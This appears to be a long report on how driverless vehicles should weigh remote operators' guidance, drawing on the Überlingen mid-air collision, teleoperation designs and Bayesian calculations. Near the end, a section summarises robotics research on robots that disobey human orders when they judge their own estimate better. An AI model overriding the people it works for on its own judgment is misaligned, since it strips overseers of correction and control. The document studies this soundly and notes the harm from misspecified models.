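| 36 | TCAS issues "climb" in the Tupolev and "descend" in the Boeing |
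| 34 | The Boeing's pilot switches off the autopilot and starts down |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the "climb" advisory, and the instructor replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledges it |
| 22 | TCAS issues "increase descent" in the Boeing, and the pilot complies |
| 19 | The controller gives the Tupolev's crew the wrong position for the Boeing |
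| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent", which the controller doesn't hear |
| 8 | TCAS issues "increase climb" in the Tupolev, which keeps descending |
| 0 | The jets collide at 34,890 feet |

According to the report's appendices, which open with *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*, the Tupolev began descending two seconds before the "climb" advisory. In the main text, the pilot pushed the control column forward just as the advisory sounded. Either way, the crew had already decided to descend, because the instructor had called for it while the controller was still speaking. The advisory therefore had to get the crew to reverse a decision, which is harder than prompting them to make one.

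Five people were in the Tupolev's cockpit. The instructor, whom the BFU considers the pilot in command, decided to follow the controller. The copilot, who pointed out the "climb" advisory both times, had no official duties on that flight. Six seconds after the advisory, the pilot at the controls pulled the column back a little. He may have been responding to the advisory, but the BFU thinks he was only adjusting the rate of descent. The controller's second instruction then ended the discussion.

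### A message that was wrong and out of date

The controller told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was at their two o'clock position, ahead and to the right, when it was actually at ten o'clock, ahead and to the left. The instructor asked where it was, and the copilot correctly answered that it was on the left. The BFU concludes from the cockpit recording that the instructor had looked for it ahead and to the right without finding it.

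The controller also gave the Boeing's altitude as 36,000 feet, although it had descended by about 400 feet. His radar picture updated only every 12 seconds, so he couldn't see the descent until eight seconds before the collision. His message was both wrong and out of date, two faults that also affect guidance to driverless vehicles.

In a dissenting statement in the appendices, Russia argued that the crew could not follow TCAS because the controller had told them of traffic above them. That false report may help explain why they didn't change course in the last 19 seconds, but it can't explain the preceding 17 seconds, when they had the "climb" advisory and had not yet heard the report.

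### One controller at two workstations

Two controllers were on duty in Zurich that night, but one had gone to rest, a practice the managers had tolerated for years. The other was responsible for all of Zurich's airspace and also had to guide a delayed Airbus toward Friedrichshafen. The Airbus was on another radio frequency, so he had to move between two adjacent workstations to talk to everyone.

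Technicians were working on the center's systems at the same time, which removed several safeguards:

- The radar was running in a backup mode without the visual warning that two aircraft were getting too close.
- An audible warning went off 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the control room heard it.
- The technicians had switched off the main phone system, and the backup had a fault. The controller tried seven times to reach Friedrichshafen.
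- Controllers in Karlsruhe received a warning about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to phone Zurich, without success.

The controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend a minute too late to keep the jets properly separated. The BFU concluded that he could not carry out all his tasks safely. Once he saw the Tupolev descending, he considered the problem solved and turned back to the Airbus. He missed the Boeing crew's report that they were descending, which overlapped with a call from the Airbus.

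He had no other way to learn about the advisories, because the automatic link for sending them to controllers was not yet in use. He repeated his instruction because the Tupolev's crew hadn't acknowledged it, and he could not know that they were discussing an advisory to do the opposite.

### Two instructions that would each have worked

The investigation found that the jets would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS. It also found that the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted, because the Boeing would have stayed level. The jets collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. Better instructions from either source would not have removed that danger, because the crews also needed to know which source took precedence.

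The written rules didn't settle whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, described TCAS as an aid and left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority". It also warned against maneuvering opposite to an advisory, but in an annex of mainly technical specifications. In its guide, the manufacturer called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, yet required pilots to follow an advisory that conflicted with a controller's clearance.

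The Tupolev's flight manual was contradictory too. It ranked the controller's instructions among the most important means of avoiding a collision but also prohibited maneuvers against a TCAS advisory. The Boeing operator's manual was clearer and told crews never to maneuver against an advisory. The Boeing's pilots had also practiced responding to TCAS in a simulator, but the Tupolev's crew had not.

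The BFU argues that pilots have no better basis than TCAS itself for deciding which instruction to follow, even though they are on board and may notice something it can't detect. On that dark night, the Tupolev's crew could see the Boeing's lights but could not reliably judge its altitude or path. They also had very little time to compare the two instructions.

### Giving TCAS the last word

The rule is now much clearer. According to OPSGROUP, a network of flight operations staff, ICAO's position is that pilots must follow a resolution advisory unless something more dangerous, such as terrain or a stall, threatens the aircraft. A controller's conflicting instruction isn't such a danger, so TCAS takes precedence.

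Controllers have a matching rule, which already existed in 2002. Once a pilot reports following an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports returning to the earlier clearance. The rule did not help in Zurich because the controller never heard the report.

The order of priority depends on which danger is more urgent and which source has better information about it, not on a general ranking of machines above people. Under the exception for terrain, TCAS advisories sometimes come second, and the Tupolev's manual already put warnings about the ground above them.

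### Software for a crew that does not comply

Engineers also worked on what TCAS should do when one crew doesn't follow its advisory. The obvious remedy is to reverse the advisories. If the Tupolev keeps descending, TCAS can switch the Boeing's advisory from descend to climb.

The version in both jets could already do this, but only under certain conditions. At least nine seconds had to have passed since the original advisory, and at least four had to remain before the calculated collision. The new direction had to give more predicted separation than the old one, and the aircraft already had to be more than 100 feet apart in that direction. The designers wanted to prevent frequent reversals, which would have made pilots trust TCAS less.

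At Überlingen, these conditions prevented a reversal when the crews needed one. Both jets descended at nearly the same rate and stayed within about 100 feet of each other in altitude, so TCAS kept instructing the Boeing's crew to descend.

Engineers had developed a modification to the TCAS software, called CP 112, before the accident. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organization, later simulated the encounter with it. According to the BFU, the modified software would have issued a reversal and given the jets enough vertical separation if the Boeing's crew had followed it. Because TCAS coordinates reversals, it would also have instructed the Tupolev's crew to descend, which they were already doing. Revised reversal logic later became part of TCAS version 7.1.

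A reversal doesn't depend on persuading the crew that ignored its advisory. However, the crew that complied has to change direction with only seconds left. The reversal could also fail if the other crew started to follow its original advisory at the same moment.

### How often pilots comply

A clear rule has not made pilots comply reliably. In *What's going on up there?*, Drozdowski and Michalski used radar data from nine million flight hours to check how crews responded to resolution advisories. They classified only 38 percent of the advisories as followed. In 58 percent, the crew didn't follow the advisory or flew the opposite way. Compliance was much better 12 seconds after an advisory, but crews were still flying almost a third of the advisories incorrectly.

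*TCAS Needs Your Help!*, from the international controllers' federation IFATCA, reports that 34 percent of responses in the study went in the opposite direction. FlightGlobal puts the figure at up to 22 percent, apparently for "climb" and "descend" advisories only. It also reports that correct responses to those two types never exceeded 30 percent, however long the advisory lasted, and that about half the pilots didn't reach the required rate of climb or descent.

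The study counts a pilot who climbs too slowly as a failure, even though that pilot may still avoid the other aircraft, so these figures don't mean that most crews repeat the Tupolev's mistake. EUROCONTROL said the study was not well suited to determining whether incorrect responses made flying less safe. The study also didn't examine why pilots failed to comply, according to the summary *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, so it can't show how often a controller's instruction was the reason.

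The result also depends on how strictly researchers define compliance. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) found that pilots complied for an average of 96.6 percent of an advisory's duration, but complied fully in only 68 percent of test runs. Training helped, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. An automatic response led to full compliance more often, but did much worse when the advisory was to climb through the other aircraft's altitude.

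Manufacturers have also tried to make compliance easier. Airbus describes one function that helps crews fly an advisory through the autopilot or its guidance display, and another that reduces the number of advisories in busy airspace. Neither helps if TCAS isn't fully working, and Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) found that some aircraft in core European airspace fly every day with TCAS out of service or in a mode that gives only traffic advisories.

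### What carries over to the road

The Tupolev's crew had to choose between conflicting instructions while the aircraft was already descending. In a driverless vehicle, the designers choose in advance which instruction takes priority, and the software applies their rule every time, so the same compliance problem doesn't arise. But if the rule doesn't fit the situation, there is no crew on board to notice.

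TCAS also has a much narrower job than an ADS. It deals only with other aircraft that have working transponders, and it receives their altitude and measures their distance directly. It can also coordinate with the other aircraft. A vehicle at a construction site has to deal with cones, workers and cyclists, and it can't send a cyclist a matching instruction.

The biggest difference is that a driverless vehicle contacts a remote operator because its own reading is in doubt, while TCAS doesn't request help from the controller. If the ADS always took precedence, the operator's answer could never change what the vehicle did, and a vehicle that couldn't interpret the cones would stay where it was. It's also unclear what such a rule would have meant in Austin, where the ADS had stopped for the school bus but then sent a query about whether it was one.

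A narrower rule does carry over to driverless vehicles. If the sensors clearly detect a person or a vehicle in the path, braking should take precedence over the operator's guidance, as it did for the moped in San Francisco. The sensors can't measure what a row of cones means in the same way, so in that case the ADS has to weigh its own interpretation against the operator's guidance, and either could be wrong.

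The operator also needs to know when the ADS has rejected their guidance. Otherwise they may repeat it, as the controller in Zurich did. A message on the operator's screen should show the rejection and what the vehicle detected. The system should not accept the same guidance until the operator has looked at this new evidence.

An ADS also has to plan for other people not doing what it expects. TCAS kept the Boeing descending even though the Tupolev's altitude reports showed that the Tupolev was descending too. If an operator approves a pass around a parked truck because an oncoming driver seems to be yielding, the ADS should abandon the pass as soon as that driver keeps coming, while it still has room to pull back in.

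## Systems designed to limit and check what an operator can enter

A vehicle can give its sensor data priority over a remote operator's input only if its designers have decided what the operator may enter and what the vehicle checks each entry against. Robotaxi companies say their software can reject advice, but they don't publish the checks. University researchers have published several designs in enough detail to trace how an operator's wrong entry would affect the vehicle's driving.

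### A path drawn before the vehicle moves

The German government funded UNICARagil, a research project that built four driverless prototypes, including a taxi called autoTAXI. Majstorovic, Hoffmann and Diermeyer (2024), in *Trajectory Guidance*, describe how an operator can get such a vehicle past an obstacle without steering it live:

1. The operator clicks a series of points on the screen. Software joins them into a smooth path and gives each point a speed, within limits on speed and acceleration.
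2. The vehicle checks that the data arrived intact, that it can physically follow the path, and that the path is safe. If the path fails, the operator sees a message and has to draw a new one.
3. The operator looks at the scene again and approves the path, or rejects it if the traffic has changed.
4. The vehicle follows the path while the operator watches. The operator can trigger an emergency stop at any time, and the vehicle should trigger one itself if it loses the network or detects a collision risk.

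The second look in step 3 guards well against outdated guidance but less well against a misreading, because the same person draws and approves the path.

The researchers tried the design at a public demonstration on a test track near Aachen. The autoTAXI carried passengers around a 0.7-mile circuit and stopped for help at a blocked road and at an improvised construction site. One experienced operator in another building handled the construction site successfully in all 14 attempts, the first seven with a steering wheel and pedals and the next seven by drawing a path.

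Drawing a path took an average of 72.6 seconds, compared with 56.7 with the wheel. Of that time, the operator spent 21.4 seconds planning while the vehicle stood still. These figures exclude a handover of about 36 seconds in every run. Driving took about 10 percent less time than with the wheel, even though the drawn paths were longer and kept farther from the obstacles. Practice may explain some of that gain, since the operator always used the wheel first. The vehicle averaged under 3 mph with both methods.

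The demonstration provides little evidence about wrong paths. No emergency stop occurred that day, although the researchers had tested the stop earlier and measured a delay of about 70 milliseconds after the operator pressed the button. They had not tested the safety mechanisms with moving traffic. They call a collision-avoidance module a logical next step, so the automatic stop for a collision risk was probably still only planned when the autoTAXI carried its passengers.

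Even with that module, the vehicle would accept some wrong paths. It can reject a curve that is too tight for it, but it has no basis for rejecting a smooth path through a gap in the cones onto freshly poured asphalt.

### Correcting the vehicle's picture of the scene

Feiler and Diermeyer (2021), in *The Perception Modification Concept to Free the Path of An Automated Vehicle*, doubt that drawing a path for the vehicle corrects the underlying fault. A planner normally searches all the free space available to it. If a drivable path exists and the planner can't find it, the ADS has probably misperceived the scene, for example by mistaking steam for a solid object.

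Checking an operator's path against the ADS's wrong detections would reject even a correct path, just as automatic braking could keep a remotely driven car from passing a plastic bag. Feiler and Diermeyer therefore let the operator correct the detections. The operator sees the camera images together with everything the ADS has detected, and draws a polygon on the road around the false obstacle. Software between perception and planning then tags every detection inside the polygon as "ignored". The planner treats the area as free, and the ADS does the driving itself.

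The vehicle has no way to reject the polygon. Instead, a preview shows the operator the affected detections and the new path before the vehicle moves. The vehicle sets off only when the operator switches from planning mode to driving mode. The operator then has to watch the marked area and withdraw the polygon if the area stops being drivable.

According to *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (2022), the operator can also use the tool to classify an area as an obstacle instead of free space. Mistakes in this direction are usually safer, although wrongly marking an area as closed can leave a vehicle with no route, as may have happened in Chandler.

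### When the polygon covers something real

Suppose the ADS detects steam from a manhole 30 feet ahead and stops. A metal toolbox sits 3 feet behind the manhole, half hidden by the steam. The operator sees only the steam and draws a polygon from 28 to 36 feet to leave some margin. The polygon removes the steam, as intended, but also removes the toolbox. A parked car at 45 feet is outside the polygon, so the vehicle would still brake for it. If the polygon had ended at 32 feet, the vehicle would have driven through the steam and stopped for the toolbox.

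Feiler and Diermeyer tested a similar case in simulation, with a false obstacle one meter in front of a real object. They report that the operator could resolve the unnecessary stops and recognized the justified one. But they call the tests preliminary and don't give the number of operators or attempts, so readers can't calculate an error rate. The simulated vehicle could only drive straight ahead.

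Several things limit the damage in the toolbox example. A small polygon covers fewer real objects. The preview would show two ignored detections where the operator expected one, a clear warning to any operator who checks it. The researchers also want a speed limit while the vehicle drives on a modified picture, so that the operator has time to withdraw the polygon.

The speed limit has to be very low to help. If withdrawing the polygon takes about 1.4 seconds, as braking did in the remote-driving example, the vehicle covers about 6 feet in that time at 3 mph and about 25 feet at 12 mph. An operator who first notices the toolbox as the vehicle enters the steam is therefore too late even at 3 mph.

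A worse problem is that the polygon applies to an area rather than an object. If a worker walks into the area, the ADS ignores the worker too, and the operator has to notice in time. It would be safer for the ADS to ignore only the detections present when the operator drew the polygon, and to brake for anything new. This is fairly easy if the ADS keeps a list of tracked objects. It is harder if the ADS uses a grid of occupied and free cells, because a person standing in the steam would occupy cells that the ADS already ignores. Like a lane label, the correction should also expire.

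*How to Assist the Perception of Automated Vehicles Remotely* (Kerbl and Diermeyer, 2026) has since extended the idea and presented a proof of concept.

### Easy for the operator, but how accurate?

Operators seem to find this kind of correction less tiring than drawing a path. In *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, Nick, Käppler and Deml had 18 people help a vehicle in six filmed traffic situations. In each situation, participants used three methods: classifying an obstacle as free space, a static object or a dynamic object, drawing a path with a pen, and tapping waypoints. Classifying took 28 seconds on average, drawing 34 and tapping 36, though differences of this size could be chance in such a small group. Workload was clearly lowest for classifying, at 5.0 on a scale from 1 to 21, against 6.9 for drawing and 6.2 for tapping.

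The researchers measured time, workload, usability and where people looked, but not how often anyone gave the wrong answer. A method can be quick and comfortable because it leaves out the work that would reveal a mistake. With only three buttons, a participant can classify an obstacle without considering where the vehicle will go next.

All 18 participants rated the front camera view 7 out of 7 for relevance, but they gave sensor information 2.4. The display in the study was static and showed no sensor faults, so participants had little reason to value sensor information. If working operators also favor the video, however, a preview that lists the ignored detections won't help much unless it appears on top of the video.

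### Choosing a command

*Guiding, not Driving* (Tener and Lanir, 2025) presents a tablet interface that limits the operator in a different way. The operator picks a command such as "Bypass from Left" and confirms or cancels it, and the vehicle works out the maneuver. The software suggests commands that fit the reason for the stop. If the software has identified the wrong reason, the operator can open a full list of commands, draw a path on a map, or switch to a steering wheel.

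Fourteen people with a background in remote operation, many of them former army operators, tried the interface in three situations: police blocking the road, a busy intersection, and a fallen tree. All but one considered discrete commands realistic and desirable. One participant guessed that commands would be enough in seven out of ten cases. Four preferred a steering wheel at the busy intersection, and one wanted to be able to swerve there if a motorcycle appeared.

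Even a short list of commands leaves room for misunderstanding. Five participants wanted changes to "Progress Slowly", and one asked whether the vehicle would move a fixed distance and stop or do something else. The vehicle could drive 30 feet when the operator expected 10, without an obvious error by the operator or fault in the vehicle. "No" was open to misunderstanding in the same way in Austin. One participant suggested showing the distance on the video, which would let the operator cancel before the vehicle moves.

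The prototype consisted of 175 linked screens with no live vehicle behind them, and it mostly lacked error handling. Testing it therefore showed that experienced operators like commands, but could not show what happens after an operator enters a wrong one. Three participants pointed out that people may miss a warning at the edge of the screen because the video holds their attention. A rejection message should therefore appear in the middle of the video.

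Tener and Lanir propose that the operator should be able to override the vehicle's own checks for a logical constraint, such as a solid line or a shadow, but not for a physical obstacle, such as a wall or a deep puddle.

The rule works for the wall, which the sensors detect clearly. But a vehicle that could reliably tell a shadow from an object would not have stopped for the shadow, so in such cases the operator decides which kind of constraint it is, and the rule only enforces the operator's opinion. A red light and a school bus's stop arm would presumably also count as logical constraints, so they would need stricter conditions than a solid line beside a fallen tree.

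### Approving what the vehicle proposes

The operator has even fewer choices if the vehicle suggests the maneuver. In *Dynamic Collaborative Path Planning for Remote Assistance of Highly-Automated Vehicles*, the ADS works out which of its normal operating limits it would have to relax to get past an obstacle. It shows the operator one or more paths, each with the change it requires, and the operator picks one. The operator can't send the vehicle along a path the ADS hasn't planned, and only has to judge whether the exception is acceptable. The researchers have demonstrated this in simulation.

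*Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs* (Le Large, Brecht and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gives the operator more influence. The operator changes the planner's limits, such as how far forward or left the vehicle may go. The planner then proposes a path within the new limits, and the vehicle stays where it is until the operator approves. If the operator rejects the proposal, they have to change the limits again. Once the vehicle is moving, the approval signal has to keep arriving, which protects against a lost connection.

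In one simulation, a vehicle stops for a smoking manhole cover and requests help after standing still for 25 seconds. The operator takes 26 seconds to study the scene and move the forward limit beyond the smoke. Four seconds later, the operator approves the proposed path, and the vehicle drives through the smoke, which its perception system still reports as an obstacle.

This was the right outcome for smoke. But if the smoke had hidden a real object, the operator could have followed the same steps and approved the same path. Reviewing the proposed path helps an operator notice a misplaced limit, because the path will look odd, but it helps much less if the operator has misunderstood the scene, because the path will look as expected.

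### What the patents show

Companies have claimed similar ideas in patents. Feiler and Diermeyer describe a 2019 patent from Uber Technologies in which a self-driving vehicle that can't identify an object sends the sensor data to a remote center and receives the information it needs. In other patents and patent applications from 2017 to 2019, an operator confirms, changes or rejects behavior that the vehicle suggests, or marks corridors that the vehicle must not use.

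As Feiler and Diermeyer summarize these ideas, most have the operator check the vehicle, but none has the vehicle check whether the operator is right. The marked corridors are the most cautious idea because the operator can only remove options.

A patent doesn't show that any vehicle on the road uses the system it describes, or that the system works. Feiler and Diermeyer found no published implementation or evaluation of these ideas. Companies may have tested them privately, so a regulator who wants to know how a robotaxi treats a wrong answer from a remote operator should ask for test results.

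### The same cones for every design

Suppose road workers have closed the right lane and placed cones along the line between it and the left lane, which traffic should use. The right lane is empty as far as the cameras can see. The ADS has stopped because it can't tell which lane is closed, and the operator wrongly believes it is the left one. The table shows how each design would work in this scene, based on the published descriptions.

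| Design | What the operator enters | What could stop a mistake | Mistake that gets through | When the vehicle stays stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn path | Points along one lane | A path the vehicle can't follow | A smooth path along the closed lane | The operator can't see far enough to plan |
| Perception modification | An area to treat as free | The operator, during the preview | Real cones removed, so the vehicle may hit them | The cones are real, so there is nothing to correct |
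| Command | "Bypass from Left" or its opposite | An obstacle in the chosen lane | A bypass through the closed lane | No command fits the layout |
| Approval | One of the vehicle's own paths | The vehicle offers only paths it can plan | A proposed path along the closed lane | The vehicle has no path to offer |
| Edited limits | New boundaries for the planner | The operator, if the proposed path looks odd | Boundaries that lead into the closed lane | The planner finds no path within the boundaries |

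Four of the five designs let an operator send the vehicle into an empty closed lane, as in the Chandler example, because such a lane passes an obstacle check just as an open one does. A closure notice from the road authority would help. The fifth design, perception modification, avoids this mistake only because it doesn't address which lane is closed.

In *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues, 2024), eight experts from research and industry considered a similar scene, in which a vehicle had stopped at an unmapped construction site where cones marked the lanes. They ranked six ways of helping it. Across all five scenarios in the workshop, they also rated how much risk an operator's mistake would create and how well the operator could control the situation. In the table, 1 is the best rank.

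| Design | Least risk from operator error | Control for the operator | Construction site with cones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving or adjusting the vehicle's plan | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Waypoints that the vehicle turns into a path | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Perception modification | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Remote driving with collision avoidance | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Drawn path with set speeds | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Remote driving without collision avoidance | 6 | 1 | 4 |

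The experts ranked perception modification last for handling the cones, and one thought it couldn't solve the problem at all. Remote driving with collision avoidance came first there, although the experts ranked it only fourth for limiting the harm from mistakes. They ranked drawing a path low partly because they assumed it would lack collision avoidance, so a version with it might do better.

These ranks are expert opinions about schematic designs, and the workshop did not test what happens when an operator enters wrong guidance. The experts reasoned that less involvement by the operator means less risk from the operator's errors. That is plausible for steering mistakes but less convincing for mistakes about what the scene means, since the operator in Austin contributed only one word.

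### Fewer mistakes, more stuck vehicles

The workshop's two rankings are almost opposite because each restriction on the operator also rules out some correct answers. Preventing operators from drawing a path stops them from drawing a bad one, but also from leading the vehicle around a layout that the software doesn't understand. If commands really are enough in seven cases out of ten, a company that offers only commands has to send a crew to the other three, even when the vehicle has stopped in fast traffic.

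The researchers respond by offering operators several tools. Brecht and colleagues recommend combining perception modification, approval of the vehicle's plans, and remote driving with collision avoidance, and Tener and Lanir put the switch to steering-wheel control on the same tablet as the commands. Having several tools gets more vehicles moving, but it weakens the protection that the narrow tools provide. If the vehicle rejects "Bypass from Left", an operator who is sure of being right can switch to the wheel and make the same mistake by hand.

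The reason the narrow tool failed should therefore determine whether the operator may move on to a wider one. If the ADS had no path to offer, it is reasonable to let the operator draw one. If the ADS rejected the guidance because its sensors detected something in the way, the wider tools should stay locked for that obstacle until a second operator has looked at it.

Some restrictions would also rarely leave a vehicle stuck, such as a limit on the size of a polygon or a rule that the vehicle brakes for anything new inside it. Strict limits and checks should apply to entries that make the vehicle move, since there is little reason to restrict guidance that keeps it where it is, such as an "unsure" or a report that both lanes are closed.

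## When a vehicle should ask, and when it should believe the answer

When the sensors can't settle a question, such as whether a bus's red lights are flashing, the ADS has to weigh the operator's answer against its own uncertain reading. Its designers have to choose how uncertain the ADS must be before it requests help (the asking threshold) and how confident it must be before it acts on guidance (the acceptance threshold). They can estimate both if they know how often operators are wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

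### What one "no" is worth

Suppose a vehicle has stopped for a possible school bus, as in Austin. The numbers here are invented. Based on its sensors, the ADS estimates a 70 percent chance that the bus's signals are active. Operators answer correctly 97 percent of the time, whether the signals are on or off. The ADS asks whether the signals are active, and the operator answers "no".

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence, is easiest to use with odds. Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so 70 percent corresponds to odds of 70 to 30, or about 2.33. The rule is then a single multiplication:

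odds after the answer = odds before the answer × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how often operators say "no" when the signals are active, divided by how often they say "no" when the signals are off. Here that is 0.03 divided by 0.97, or about 0.031. Multiplying the prior odds of 2.33 by 0.031 gives odds of about 0.072 that the signals are active, a probability of about 6.7 percent.

The answer lowers the ADS's estimate from 70 percent to 6.7 percent, but that still leaves about one chance in 15 that students are getting on or off. This risk is higher than the operators' 3 percent error rate because the vehicle's own evidence made active signals more likely than not before anyone answered.

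### How sure the vehicle must be before it passes

Whether 6.7 percent is low enough depends on what the mistakes cost. Call the probability of active signals p. If the vehicle passes, it is wrong with probability p. If it waits, it is wrong with probability 1 − p. Passing is the better choice only if

p × cost of wrongly passing < (1 − p) × cost of wrongly waiting

If wrongly passing is 1,000 times as bad as wrongly waiting, the vehicle should pass only if p is below 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1 percent. It should therefore wait after the operator's "no".

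People will disagree about the figure of 1,000, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. One "no" would justify passing only if a wrong pass were less than about 14 times as bad as a wrong wait, and hardly anyone would accept a car driving past boarding children to avoid 14 short delays. Better operators would help, but for one "no" to be enough at a ratio of 1,000, they could miss no more than about one in 2,400 active signals.

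The risk of waiting also varies. Behind a school bus it is small, since other traffic is supposed to wait too. If the vehicle is blocking an ambulance, waiting may be more dangerous than moving, so a fixed threshold for deciding whether to wait would be wrong.

### A second operator with the same blind spot

One remedy is to ask a second operator. If that operator also says "no", and the two operators' mistakes are independent, the ADS can multiply the odds by 0.031 again. That leaves about 0.2 percent, which is still above the threshold. A third independent "no" would bring it well below.

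But operators' mistakes are often related. Two people watching the same video feed see the same smear on the lens and the same van blocking half the bus. They also have the same training and read the same badly worded question. Suppose the second operator repeats half of the first one's misses. The likelihood ratio for the second "no" is then 0.5 divided by 0.97, or about 0.52, so that answer only cuts the odds roughly in half.

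| What the ADS has | Probability of active signals | Low enough to pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own reading | 70% | No |
| One "no" | 6.7% | No |
| Two "no"s, second operator repeats half of the first one's misses | 3.6% | No |
| Two independent "no"s | 0.2% | No |
| Three independent "no"s | Less than 0.01% | Yes |

If each additional operator also missed half of what all the earlier ones had missed, the ADS would need eight "no"s in total to get below 0.1 percent.

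Hiding the first answer from the second operator prevents copying, but both operators still see the scene through the same dirty lens. A different kind of evidence usually helps more than another person looking at the same picture. Suppose that after the first "no", the vehicle's lidar gets a clear view of the side of the bus and detects no extended stop arm, and that with such a view it misses an extended arm only once in 100 times. If the lidar's mistakes are unrelated to the operator's, this observation lowers the probability that the arm is extended from 6.7 percent to about 0.07 percent, a larger drop than a second independent operator would provide.

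A company can measure how closely its operators' mistakes are related, for example by showing 10,000 recorded clips of buses with active signals to two operators each. With a miss rate of 3 percent, the first operators would miss about 300 of them. The second operators would miss about nine of those 300 if the errors were independent, and about 150 if half of the errors were shared. Even a much smaller test would show which figure is closer to the truth.

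### Operators get the hard cases

The 3 percent miss rate is an average and may not apply to the cases that reach an operator. An ADS that recognizes clear school buses by itself sends only the doubtful ones, and whatever made a bus hard for the software to recognize, such as low sun or a truck in the way, often makes it harder for a person too. An operator who scores 97 percent on a training test with ordinary scenes could do much worse on these cases.

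Suppose 90 percent of buses are easy to judge and 10 percent are hard. Operators miss active signals on 1 percent of the easy buses and 21 percent of the hard ones, which still averages to 3 percent. If an operator answers "no" about a hard bus, the probability that its signals are active is about 34 percent, even if operators recognize inactive signals just as well on hard buses. An ADS that used the average miss rate would estimate 6.7 percent.

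Because some buses are harder to judge than others, operators' mistakes are also correlated, even if they never see each other's answers. A bus that the first operator missed is more likely to be a hard one, so the second operator will miss about 15 percent of those buses, five times the average rate. Treating the two answers as independent would overstate how much the second one adds.

The remedy is to measure operators' accuracy on the requests that vehicles actually send, separately for each type of question and for conditions such as night or rain. The vehicle's own 70 percent estimate needs the same check. Among all the buses that the ADS rates at 70 percent, about 70 percent should have active signals. If the true share is 90 percent, then after a single "no" from an average operator, the chance that the signals are active is still about 22 percent. An overconfident or underconfident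 ADS therefore distorts the result as much as an unreliable operator does.

### Robots that overrule their owners

Bayes' rule gives a machine a reason to overrule a person. Robotics researchers have studied when that works and when it goes wrong. However, they looked at what people want from a robot, whereas a remote operator mostly reports facts about a scene.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyzes a model in which a person gives a robot one order per round. The person knows what they want, but the robot doesn't. The person is "noisily rational": they usually order the best action, and they make small mistakes more often than big ones. The robot estimates the person's preferences from all the orders so far and takes the action that best fits that estimate, even if the person has just ordered something else. The paper compares this robot with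 one that always obeys.

They proved that if the robot's model is correct, the best robot of this kind does at least as well on average as the obedient one, and does better unless the person always gives the best order. In simulations with ten possible actions, the robot obeyed less often as it learned, until it followed an order only when the order was the best choice. With a less reliable person, the robot eventually gained more by choosing its own actions, but the gain took longer to appear because unreliable orders are poor evidence of what the person wants.

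This result reverses if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about, so it doesn't clearly favor an ADS that overrules its operators freely. In the simulations, a robot with such a model disobeyed more often than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that obeyed every order. Adding irrelevant considerations to the model did much less harm. The robot was then more obedient than it needed to be, but still did better than one that obeyed every order.

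Milli and colleagues also found that the theoretically best robot depends on having the right figure for how error-prone the person is. A simpler robot, which picks whatever preferences make the observed orders most likely, acts the same way even if that figure is wrong. It also follows the person's first order if any robot of this kind would. The bus calculation shares the best robot's weakness, because its result changes a lot if the 3 percent is really 21 percent.

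The simpler robot can also test its own model. It always obeys the first ten orders. For each one, it fits its model to that order alone and checks whether it would then choose the ordered action. With a good model, it nearly always would. If it often would not, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, the test improved the robot's performance when its model was incomplete and made no difference when the model was complete.

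A driverless vehicle on a public road shouldn't obey the first ten answers it gets from remote operators, since one of them may be the wrong "go" that the check is meant to catch. But a company could run a similar test on its logs by looking for a type of scene where the ADS repeatedly disagrees with operators who turn out to be right, which would suggest a gap in the software.

The robot in the model improves by learning from many orders given by one person whose preferences stay the same. An ADS can't improve this way as easily, because it gets one answer from whichever operator is free, about a scene that may never recur.

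### Ignoring a push that makes no sense

A machine with an incomplete model can also learn the wrong thing from a correction. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studies a robot arm that carries a cup and adjusts its plan when someone pushes it. In the paper's example, a woman pushes the arm to keep it farther from her body. The software doesn't track distance from people, but it does track height above the table, which the push happens to change. A robot using an ordinary learning method therefore infers that she wants the cup closer to the table.

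Their method compares the actual push with the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the things the robot tracks. Someone who wants the cup lower will push it more or less straight down. If the person pushed mostly sideways, much of their effort did nothing to change the height, so they probably meant something else. The robot learns less from pushes that look more wasteful.

In a first experiment, 12 people each deliberately corrected a robot arm, and the researchers calculated how the robot would have interpreted each push if it had known about only some of the features. Pushes that concerned a known feature scored significantly higher than the others. The other pushes still changed the known features noticeably, so a robot that trusts every correction makes mistakes.

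The researchers then tried the method live with another 12 people, most with technical backgrounds. The arm carried the cup too high or at the wrong angle, and the software either did or didn't account for the feature the person wanted to fix. When it didn't, the cautious robot stayed significantly closer to the desired behavior than one that learned from every push, but otherwise the researchers found no significant difference between the two. Participants also noticed fewer unwanted changes with the cautious robot.

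They didn't rate it significantly better at completing the task, though. Ignoring a push that the software can't explain prevents new mistakes but doesn't fix the problem that made the person push.

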